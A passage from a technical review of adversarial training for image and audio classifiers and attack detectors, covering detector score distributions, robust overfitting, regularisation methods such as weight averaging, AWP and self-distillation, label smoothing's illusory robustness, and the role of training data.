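The worked example is also too simple to fit these figures. If clean scores and scores under the ℓ2 attack followed bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 64.5% would put their centres about half a standard deviation apart, and the verifier would catch about 13% of the attacks. It caught far fewer, so the attacked scores must be more tightly clustered than the example assumes, as one would expect from an attack designed to keep the score just low enough to avoid detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report rates and AUCs rather than score distributions, so it is unknown whether scores under the two attacks would form separate peaks.

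### An audio detector that adversarial training helped

Zhang, Hao and colleagues got very different results from two kinds of adversarial training on the same voice detector. They first added random distortions, such as noise and filtering, to the training recordings. They then tried ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the waveform directly, and their own method, F-SAT, which changes only the strength of frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz. The table gives the percentage of fake recordings that each detector caught.

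| Training | No attack (%) | Waveform attack (%) | Frequency attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Random distortions | 94.7 | 66.1 | 57.3 |
| Random distortions and waveform attacks | 82.5 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| Random distortions and F-SAT | 96.4 | 88.0 | 91.5 |

Training on waveform attacks made the detector much worse at catching fakes altered by those attacks, so including an attack in training doesn't guarantee that the detector learns to handle it. F-SAT did far better against waveform attacks without training on them. Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt most of the features that separate real from fake voices, and that restricting the attack keeps the task learnable.

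The size of F-SAT's advantage is less certain. The PGD attacks in the main comparison took only two steps, each two-fifths of the budget. An attack that starts from the original recording can't reach the edge of the allowed set in two such steps, so a longer attack could lower these figures considerably.

Changing the frequency range shows another problem with fixed thresholds. When F-SAT covered all frequencies up to 8 kHz, the detector correctly classified 97.8% of real recordings and 79.5% of fakes under the waveform attack. With the 4–8 kHz range, it correctly classified 90.2% and 88.0%. The average barely changed, from 88.7% to 89.1%, so most of the apparent gain on fakes could have come from a shift in all the scores rather than better separation. AUC or the full score distributions would show whether separation improved. Against frequency attacks, by contrast, the average rose from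 86.1% to 92.4%.

In another experiment, Zhang, Hao and colleagues perturbed the phase of the high frequencies (the timing of their waves) instead of their strength. Accuracy on unattacked recordings dropped substantially, and they suggest that the detector may have overfitted to artifacts of the phase perturbations. Separate score plots could help test this. If they are right, recordings with phase perturbations should form their own high-scoring group, clearly apart from unattacked fakes and from fakes altered in other ways.

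### How scores change during robust overfitting

The most direct measurements of output distributions during adversarial training come from classifiers. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked the largest logit for each image, a rough measure of the network's confidence. In standard training, the distribution of these logits quickly became nearly symmetric around a high value, while in adversarial training it had a low average and a long tail of confident predictions for most of the run.

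Late in adversarial training, the distribution on the training images also became largely symmetric, with a high average, while on test images it remained strongly skewed. The network had become confident about nearly all the images it trained on but not about new ones. Seguin and colleagues say this may be related to the overfitting that follows a drop in the learning rate, but they don't test the connection further.

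The timing suggests overfitting, and the result fits the evidence that networks eventually memorize hard training examples. But the possible sign of overfitting here is a difference in shape between the training and test score distributions. Neither has a second peak, so a developer who looked only for extra peaks would have missed the difference.

Seguin and colleagues also found that robust and ordinary networks are confident about different images. They ranked the test images of each class by each network's confidence, then counted the images whose positions in two networks' rankings differed by more than half the ranking's length. On average, 11.8% of images differed by this much between a robust network and an ordinary one, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. Robust networks were more confident about objects on plain backgrounds. A group of high scores may therefore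 reflect the composition of the photographs, and looking at the images in each peak is an easy way to check.

### A diagnostic procedure

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) separates two kinds of overfitting in a neighbouring field, the detection of hidden backdoors in AI models. Testers in the US research program it describes checked whether each detector had memorized its examples by running it on the training, test and holdout data from its own round of the competition. They checked whether a detector had become too specialized by running it on models from other rounds. They could run this second check only for some rounds, because many detectors worked with just one type of task or data.

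For attack detectors, the equivalent is to hold out both inputs and attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on PGD alone and tested it, without retraining, on four other attacks, including AutoAttack. The detector still separated clean and attacked images well, so an unfamiliar attack doesn't always produce a low-scoring group, even when the detector was trained on only one attack.

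Dividing attacks into "seen" and "unseen" is often too crude. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, point out that researchers may train a system on one width of blur, test it on another and call the result generalization. They propose three labels:

- Seen: training included this kind of distortion, and the test uses a setting within the training range.
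- Out of range: training included this kind of distortion, but the test uses a setting outside the training range.
- Unseen: training did not include this kind of distortion at all.

For a detector trained on ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255, a test at 4/255 would count as seen if training covered budgets that small. A test at 12/255 would count as out of range, and a rotation would count as unseen.

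Their watermarking experiments show why these labels describe the training data rather than what the model learned. They fine-tuned a network that reads hidden messages from images on real H.264 video compression. At a compression setting it had trained on, the network then misread 20.3% of bits, up from 10.9% before fine-tuning. Another version, fine-tuned only on colour changes, blur and a similar effect, misread 7.5% of bits under salt-and-pepper noise, which it had not been trained on, while the original network misread 40.5%. The experiments concern watermarks, but waveform training of the voice detector failed in much the same way.

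Bistroń and Piotrowski also recommend measuring how much each distortion changes the image, but severity alone doesn't predict the damage. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the images by almost the same amount on their scale, but the error rate was 0.01% for brightness and 49.3% for cropping, which is close to guessing. Cropping moved the parts of the image that carried the message. Recording both whether each distortion was used in training and how severe it was makes it easier to tell an unfamiliar perturbation from one that is just large.

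With these precautions, a developer who suspects that a detector has overfitted could proceed as follows:

1. Set the threshold on clean validation inputs at a stated false-positive rate, and keep it fixed.
2. Take new inputs and apply the training attack, the same attack at several values of ε, other kinds of attack and an adaptive attack on the detector.
3. For each attacked input, record its class and source, the attack, ε, the measured size of the change, the training status and whether the attack fooled the classifier.
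4. Plot the raw scores of each group separately, mark the threshold, and calculate the group's AUC and detection rate.
5. Test each group for multiple peaks.
6. Run the training attack on the training inputs as well, and compare their scores with those of new inputs.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the best and final checkpoints, and for detectors trained from other random seeds.
8. Train two more detectors for comparison, one without any attacks and one with the missed attack added to the training set.

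The comparisons matter more than the number of peaks. The table lists some patterns and the explanation that each favours.

| Where the low-scoring group appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only under out-of-range or unseen attacks, and it shrinks when training includes them | Attack-specific overfitting |
| Under the training attack on new inputs but not on training inputs, and it grows between the best and final checkpoints | Overfitting to the training examples |
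| Also in a detector trained without attacks | The attacks or the definition of the score |
| Mostly in one class or source of data | A difference in the data |
| Only where the attack failed to fool the classifier | A mixture of successful and failed attacks |

None of these patterns is conclusive. For example, adding the missed attack also gives the detector more varied training data, which might help for other reasons. Training another detector on the same number of extra examples from the original attack would control for this.

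### Testing for multiple peaks

A histogram is a poor test for step 5, because changing the width of its bars can create or remove a peak. Hartigan's dip test is more objective. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed scores and that of the closest distribution with one peak, then estimates how often chance would produce a gap that large. Silverman's test smooths the scores until only one peak remains, then determines whether this took an unusual amount of smoothing. In a very large sample, either test can detect a dip too shallow to matter, so a developer should also report how far apart the peaks are and how many inputs belong to each.

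The bimodality coefficient is simpler but riskier. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

b = (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's skewness, which measures asymmetry, and its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. People often take a value above 5/9, or about 0.56, as a hint of two peaks. The attacked scores in the worked example have a coefficient of 0.68. But a strongly skewed distribution with only one peak can also exceed 5/9. For example, the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom has a coefficient of 0.60. Seguin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can produce strongly skewed outputs, so a high coefficient could well be a false alarm.

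Fitting two bell curves to the scores has the same weakness. Two curves will usually fit a skewed distribution better than one, even if the inputs come from a single group.

### What would establish the link

Testing the hypothesis properly would require training many detectors, perhaps several dozen, on different subsets of a fixed list of attacks. For each detector, a researcher could measure the strength of the evidence for multiple peaks on a common test set and the drop in detection rate from trained to held-out attacks. If peaks are a useful sign, they should predict this drop in new detectors better than overall AUC does. Including detectors trained without attacks would show how often the same peaks appear for other reasons.

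Even a strong correlation might be of limited use. Anyone who knows which attack produced each input can calculate each attack's detection rate directly. Peaks would be most useful in deployment, where nobody knows this, but there the attacked inputs are mixed with clean ones. If the scores of both follow normal distributions of equal width, an attack can form its own peak only when its mean is more than two standard deviations above the clean mean. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would already catch at least 64% of that attack's inputs, so the attacks it mostly misses would not form separate peaks.

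## Averaging weights, softening labels and other regularisation

Early stopping finds the best checkpoint of a training run but can't improve on it. Regularization changes the training itself so that the network fits its training examples less closely. This can keep robust accuracy from falling late in training and can also raise its peak. A developer who already stops early gains robustness only from a higher peak. Preventing the late fall is still useful because, as Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) note in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, the most robust checkpoint is often not the one with the highest clean accuracy.

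The evidence for these methods comes from image classifiers. It leaves open whether any of them would remove extra peaks from a detector's scores.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, give the update after each training step as

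θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the current set of weights, θ′ is the average, and τ is a decay rate just below 1. A common choice for τ is 0.995, according to *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022). Training continues from θ, but the developer tests and uses θ′. Averaging takes memory for a second copy of the weights and one weighted sum per step, but no extra gradient computations.

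Averaging weights removes random movement but only delays the effect of a steady drift. Suppose a single weight w has the loss w² and keeps jumping between −1 and 1. The loss is 1 at both points, but the average stays near zero, where the loss is almost zero. If the weight instead moves steadily in one direction, an exponential moving average with decay τ follows it with a delay of τ/(1 − τ) steps. With τ = 0.995, that is 199 steps, or about half an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

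This may be why averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and found that the averaged weights also became less robust after the learning rate dropped. Averaging still improved robust accuracy, and it also helped in training without robust overfitting. The 6-point gain from averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark mostly reflects a higher peak, because they compared best checkpoints.

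### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. The objective has two maximizations:

min over θ of max over v in V of E(x, y) [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation v changes the weights, and V limits its size in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Every image has its own δ, but all the images in a batch share one v. Each update goes as follows:

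1. Run PGD on the images to find each δ.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the batch's loss. This shift is v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + v.
4. Remove v and use that gradient to update θ.

AWP is meant to find weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose one solution has the loss 50w², another has the loss 0.05 + 2w², and the perturbation v can change w by up to 0.1. At w = 0, the first solution has a loss of zero and the second has a loss of 0.05, so ordinary training favours the first. But the highest loss within reach of v is 0.5 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so AWP favours the second. Sharpness-aware minimization works in a similar way.

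Wu, Xia and Wang found that networks with flatter losses had smaller gaps between robust training and test accuracy. They also report that early stopping and unlabelled data flatten the loss, although neither was designed to. This correlation doesn't establish that flatness causes the smaller gaps.

AWP adds one gradient computation to the eleven that each update already takes in training with 10-step PGD (ten for the attack and one for the update), an increase of about 9%. It can also lower clean accuracy. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to the end of the schedule. AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 40.4% to 49.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 80.3%.

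### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a teacher network. These probabilities can show that an image of a cat looks a little like a dog, which a one-hot label can't. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined self-distillation with weight averaging. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes their loss as a weighted sum of three parts:

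loss = a · L(student, label) + b · D(student, robust teacher) + c · D(student, standard teacher)

The first term is the usual adversarial loss, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. One teacher was trained adversarially and the other with standard training. Chen and colleagues suspected that networks overfit to adversarial examples generated early in training, and they expected softer targets to reduce this.

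Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.7 to 6.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 to 2.0 points in robust accuracy across several datasets, attacks and training methods. The robust teacher needs its own adversarial training run, so the procedure takes about twice as much computation as plain PGD training unless a suitable teacher already exists.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* shows that the softness of the targets matters a great deal. It mixes the teacher's probabilities with the one-hot label:

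pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

new label = λp + (1 − λ) · one-hot label

Here z is the teacher's raw output, and raising the temperature T softens the probabilities. If a teacher's raw outputs for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. If the first class is correct, mixing the T = 2 probabilities equally with the one-hot label gives 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05.

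The paper compares this fixed setting (T = 2, λ = 0.5), which Chen and colleagues had suggested, with values chosen to minimise the average cross-entropy loss on the correct labels of adversarial validation images. For CIFAR-10, the tuned values were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. The table shows how far AutoAttack accuracy fell between the best and final checkpoints of a pre-activation ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255.

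| Dataset | One-hot labels (points) | Fixed mixture (points) | Tuned mixture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.93 | 2.43 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.04 | 2.19 | 0.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.80 | 0.68 | −0.10 |

Tuning the labels nearly eliminated the fall in robust accuracy, which stayed small even when training was extended to 400 epochs. The full method from Chen and colleagues, with both teachers and averaged weights, had already reduced the fall almost to zero on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, their method left a large fall, which disappeared only with tuned labels. A single temperature for the whole dataset is still crude, because it can't correct one image's label without changing the others. The paper acknowledges this limitation and the extra computation the additional teacher requires.

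### Consistency between two views or with an averaged teacher

Consistency regularization penalizes a network for giving different predictions for versions of the same image. Tack and colleagues randomly transform each training image twice, for example by flipping, cropping or masking it, and then attack the two versions separately. Their loss is

½ [L(θ, T₁(x) + δ₁, y) + L(θ, T₂(x) + δ₂, y)] + λ · JS(p₁, p₂)

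T₁ and T₂ are the transformations, and p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two attacked images. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p₁, p₂) = ½ Σ p₁ ln(p₁/m) + ½ Σ p₂ ln(p₂/m), where m = (p₁ + p₂)/2

The sums run over the classes. JS is symmetric in the two predictions and is zero when they are identical. Tack and colleagues set λ to 1 in most experiments and used a temperature of 0.5 in this term, because adversarially trained networks tend to have low confidence. They expected the wrong answers to contain useful information about an image. In 77% of successful attacks, the network chose the class it had ranked as the most likely wrong one for the clean image.

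Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, instead compare the current network with a teacher made from its own averaged weights:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ‖f(x + δ; θ) − f(x; θ′)‖²

Here f gives the class probabilities, and θ′ is computed with the weight-averaging formula, using τ = 0.999. The student takes the attacked image as input, and the teacher takes the clean one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues test the teacher, which is usually a little more robust than the student.

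The two losses differ when both views share an error. Suppose there are two classes, and under attack the network gives both transformed versions a probability of 0.2 for the correct class and 0.8 for the wrong one. The JS term is zero because the predictions agree. If the averaged teacher gives the clean image 0.7 and 0.3, the second penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 before multiplying by λ. The two-view penalty makes predictions stable under transformations, while the teacher penalty moves the prediction on an attacked image toward an earlier, clean one.

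Using two views requires two attacks per image, which doubles the computation per update, although Tack and colleagues found that halving the number of updates barely reduced robust accuracy. The averaged teacher, by comparison, adds only a forward pass on clean images and a copy of the weights. Its penalty should start only once the teacher's predictions are useful, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues introduce it at the first drop in the learning rate. Introducing it at the start of training lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 79.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.8% to 49.6%.

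They also compared several remedies on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The AutoAttack figures are for the best checkpoint. The last column is the robust generalization gap under 10-step PGD at the end of training.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training–test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 83.6 | 47.0 | 42.1 |
| Self-distillation and weight averaging | 83.6 | 49.2 | 20.8 |
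| Temporal ensembling | 82.6 | 50.3 | 18.8 |
| Two attacked views | 84.7 | 49.2 | 17.6 |
| Averaged teacher | 83.6 | 50.8 | 17.4 |

All four remedies raised the best checkpoint's score by 2 to 4 points and cut the training–test gap by at least half. The order of the top two is uncertain because the averaged teacher leads temporal ensembling by only half a point, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues developed the averaged teacher themselves.

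One ablation of the averaged-teacher method removed the averaging by using the student as its own teacher, and the training–test gap barely changed. The penalty was therefore responsible for most of the reduction in the gap, while averaging made the model slightly more robust.

Most of the two-view method's benefit came from the transformations. The final network's accuracy under 100-step PGD was 44.9% with the usual cropping and flipping, 50.0% with masking as well, and 55.2% with AutoAugment, a more varied set of transformations. Adding the consistency penalty raised it only to 56.4%. Both views had to be attacked for the penalty to help, since applying it to the clean views lowered accuracy to 53.1%.

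Wu, Wang and Chen soften the training labels by mixing each one-hot label with the averaged teacher's probabilities, so they don't need to train a separate teacher first. They developed this method after observing that robust networks tend to have smoother outputs and better-calibrated confidence.

### Raising the peak or only closing the gap

Small differences in weight decay, batch normalization and the attack's starting point can change robust accuracy by several points, so it is safest to compare each method with its own baseline. The table does this for ResNet-18-type networks on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The AWP figures come from Wang and colleagues' comparison, those for tuned self-distillation from *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, and those for two views from Tack and colleagues.

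| Added method | Base method | Best checkpoint, before and after (%) | Final checkpoint, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | PGD | 47.5 → 50.1 | 42.3 → 49.9 |
| Tuned self-distillation | PGD | 47.4 → 49.1 | 41.4 → 48.8 |
| Two attacked views | PGD | 47.6 → 49.1 | 40.4 → 48.6 |
| Tuned self-distillation | TRADES | 48.5 → 48.8 | 45.5 → 48.4 |
| Two attacked views | TRADES | 49.3 → 49.0 | 46.3 → 47.7 |

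With plain PGD training, all three methods raised the peak, but they raised the final checkpoint much more. A developer who already stops early would gain between 1.4 and 2.6 points. With TRADES, self-distillation and the two-view method mainly closed the gap between the peak and the final checkpoint, and the two-view method slightly lowered the peak.

One likely reason is that TRADES already uses a form of consistency regularization, penalizing differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, so another such penalty adds less. The overlap is only partial, since the averaged teacher still raised the best TRADES checkpoint from 49.6% to 51.2% in the comparison by Zhang, Gao and colleagues.

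The benefit also depends on the data and the network. On CIFAR-100, two views raised a PGD-trained network's best checkpoint only from 25.4% to 25.5%, but its final checkpoint from 19.9% to 24.6%. With a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, they raised the best checkpoint by 2.8 points, to 54.1%.

Tack and colleagues also compared AWP with two views, using fully trained networks. On CIFAR-10, AWP was more accurate under AutoAttack (49.6% against 48.6%), while two views was more accurate under 100-step PGD (56.4% against 55.4%) and on clean images (86.5% against 80.3%). With only a tenth of the training images, two views reached 41.2% under PGD and AWP reached 34.7%. Some of that advantage probably came from the more varied transformations.

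The choice of test attack can thus reverse a ranking or inflate a gain. At the best checkpoint, two views improved PGD training by 4.7 points under 100-step PGD but by only 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

### Label smoothing and misleading attacks

Label smoothing is the simplest way to soften labels. It needs no teacher and adds almost no computation. With K classes and smoothing strength α, the new label for class k is

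(1 − α)yₖ + α/K

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the correct class gets 0.19 and every other class gets 0.09. The target for the gap between their logits is then only about 0.75.

In 2019, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues argued in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that simple regularization, including label smoothing, could mimic how adversarial training makes networks robust. This would have saved a lot of computation, because label smoothing doesn't require adversarial examples.

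Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* that the robustness was mostly illusory. They trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.9 and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing only (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
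| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| PGD with many different target classes | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| PGD with automatic step size | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| PGD with varied starting points | 0.2 | 49.1 |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network | 8.2 | 85.2 |

Label smoothing made the network's gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. It therefore seemed to work much better than adversarial training under ordinary PGD, but better searches found adversarial examples for almost every image, as did attacks that never used the smoothed network's gradients. Fu and colleagues could not fully explain why smoothing affected the gradients this way, but they found that larger steps and varied starting points helped the attacks escape from unhelpful directions.

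Between the first two attacks in the table, accuracy rose by more than 10 points when PGD took more, smaller steps, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy barely changed. If more steps make an attack weaker, the attack is probably failing.

These results don't rule out label softening as part of adversarial training, where the network also learns from attacked images. To find out whether softer labels have made a particular network more robust, a developer can do the following:

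1. Train two networks that differ only in their labels, and keep the best and final checkpoints of both.
2. Run AutoAttack on all four, including its gradient-free Square Attack.
3. Add PGD with many restarts, varied starting points and several step sizes.
4. Test the networks on adversarial images made with an ordinary network.
5. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

If the network with softer labels still has the higher accuracy in the step 5 comparison, the benefit is unlikely to come from misleading gradients, although an attack not yet known could show otherwise.

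Tuned self-distillation does well on much of this test. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, it raised the best checkpoint's accuracy by 1.4 points under 1,000-step PGD, 1.7 under AutoAttack, 1.8 under Square Attack and 2.0 under RayS, which uses only the network's predicted labels. Square Attack and RayS don't use gradients, so unhelpful gradients can't explain such similar gains. Chen and colleagues also tested their smoothed networks with transferred attacks to rule out this problem.

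### When a robust teacher fails

In adversarial distillation, a small network (the student) learns from a larger and more robust one (the teacher), using the teacher's probabilities as targets for attacked images. But a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, published in May 2026, traces this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly.

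To find these images, the paper trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES and distillation from four different teachers. It tested every network on attacked training images at its most robust epoch, and called an image "unlearnable" if all 60 networks misclassified it. Of the 50,000 images, 5,217 were unlearnable for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the larger Wide ResNet-34-10. Since the number falls as networks grow, the images must be hard for the student rather than impossible for every network.

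Shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images left the course of robust test accuracy almost unchanged, including its late decline, although ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of images that all 60 networks had classified correctly severely damaged robust test accuracy. The network seems to memorize the unlearnable images without learning anything useful from their labels.

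The teacher's confidence determines how strongly it pushes the student to do this. With two classes, let q be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class and p the student's. The loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to the student's raw output is p − q. Suppose the student can't tell the classes apart, so p = 0.5. If the teacher is also unsure (q = 0.5), the slope is zero and the image has no effect. If the teacher is confident (q = 0.99), the slope is −0.49, almost the same as the −0.5 from a one-hot label. The student can't use the feature that makes the teacher confident, so it lowers its loss by memorizing noise in the image.

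The paper proves a version of this for a two-layer student. Some training examples contain a feature the student can learn, and a few contain one it can't represent. With an unsure teacher, robust error on new learnable examples approaches zero. With a confident teacher, the student learns the useful feature equally well, but it also memorizes noise that an attacker can exploit, and robust error is close to 50% or higher. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way unless every training example is learnable.

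Like the benign-overfitting theorem, the proof requires far more dimensions than CIFAR-10 images have. Still, the paper found the same pattern in simulations with 200 examples and only 100 dimensions, and on real images. When up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images were replaced with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting worsened under PGD training and with a confident teacher, but test accuracy stayed stable with an unsure teacher.

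The practical measure is the teacher's average entropy on attacked versions of the unlearnable images. It is zero when the teacher assigns all the probability to one class and 2.30 when it gives all ten classes the same probability. The table compares two teachers for a ResNet-18 student, with results averaged over five distillation methods.

| | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
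| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Student's final clean accuracy (%) | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Student's final AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 40.7 | 50.6 |
| Fall from student's best to final robust accuracy (points) | 7.2 | 0.5 |

The less robust teacher produced a student that was about 10 points more robust, and the difference was in the same direction for all five methods. This teacher, whose predictions were less confident, also seems to have raised its student's best accuracy. If the reported fall from best to final accuracy was measured under 20-step PGD, where the students finished at 42.5% and 55.0%, their best accuracies were about 49.7% and 55.5%.

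Two teachers can differ in many ways besides entropy, so it is important to compare more of them. With 19 public robust networks as teachers, the students' robustness rose with the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images and fell with the teacher's own robustness. This is still a correlation, but a self-distillation experiment supports it. A teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while the overfitted final checkpoint from the same run made it worse.

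These results fit the idea that overconfident labels cause robust overfitting. But correct labels on the unlearnable images were no better than random ones, so the harm comes from making the student fit those images confidently, whichever class the label gives.

A developer can estimate the measure before running distillation. The developer takes one PGD-trained network of the student's design, saved at its most robust epoch, finds the attacked training images it misclassifies, and runs each candidate teacher once on those images. High entropy is useful only if the teacher is also accurate on the images the student can learn, because a network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest entropy but teach the student nothing.

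## More data and more varied attacks in training

Regularization limits what a network learns from a fixed training set. Two other remedies change the training data. One adds inputs, so that each example comes up less often and is harder to memorize. The other adds perturbations, so that the network trains on more than one altered version of each input.

### Why robust accuracy takes more data

A simple classifier shows why robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, and every feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's weight for a feature is the label times that feature, averaged over n training examples, so it equals 1 plus an error that shrinks as n grows.

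| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | Almost 0 | About 71% |
| 9 | Almost 0 | About 1% |
| 25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

One training example is enough to classify clean inputs because the errors in the 10,000 weights point in random directions and mostly cancel. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Every error that increases a weight's absolute value therefore helps the attacker. The attack would remove half of the average margin of 10,000 if the weights were perfect, but it removes about twice the whole margin when they come from a single example.

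Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In a model of this kind, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but with any learning algorithm, robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of features. The result helps explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images, but not why robust test error starts to rise partway through training.

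### When more data makes a classifier worse

More training data can also raise the test loss. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021) proved this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* for data drawn from two Gaussian distributions and a loss that is linear in the classifier's output. As the training set grew, the test loss fell against a weak attacker, but against a medium one it fell, rose and fell again. Against a strong attacker, it rose almost from the start.

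A version with a single feature shows the mechanism. The feature x equals the label y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, the weight w lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is −y·w·x. In adversarial training, the best w is 1 or −1 if the absolute value of the average of y·x over the training set is above ε. Otherwise the best w is zero, and the classifier ignores the feature. The table shows the expected test loss when ε is 1.2, slightly larger than the feature's true signal of 1.

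| Training examples | Clean loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 0.07 |
| 25 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.005 |

With little data, the average often exceeds 1.2 by luck, so the classifier uses the feature and does well on clean inputs. With more data, it stops using the feature, because an attacker can overwhelm it. This raises clean loss and lowers robust loss. Min and colleagues' results also concern unperturbed test data, so they don't count against using more data to improve robustness. They are a reason to be wary of attack budgets large enough to overwhelm the useful features.

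### From augmentation to generated images

The first way to get more inputs was to alter existing ones. Random cropping and flipping had long been standard, but stronger augmentation had done little for robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2021 that stronger augmentation helped a good deal when combined with weight averaging. Using CutMix and no outside data, they reached 60.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

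Researchers next generated new images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares results from two such models, DDPM and the newer EDM. Each training set combines the 50,000 real images with one million generated ones. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255.

| Network | Generator | Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
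|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | DDPM | Rebuffi and colleagues | 56.7 | 28.5 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | DDPM | Rebuffi and colleagues | 60.7 | 30.8 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | EDM | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | EDM | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 65.5 | 38.7 |

The middle two rows use the same network and the same number of images, so better images probably account for much of the difference, although the training methods also differ. The number of images matters too. Wang, Pang and colleagues used up to 50 million generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100.

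More data has since brought smaller gains. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how robust accuracy depends on network size and the number and quality of training images. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached about 74% under AutoAttack. Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and they estimate that human accuracy would too, because some perturbations within the budget change what the image shows. Later that year, MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations from a trained network's features, raised the record to 75.3%.

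Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, using a very large vision transformer and web-scale training data. The leading models of 2026 do at least as well as these 2024 results, and may well do better.

### Does generated data remove the gap or delay it?

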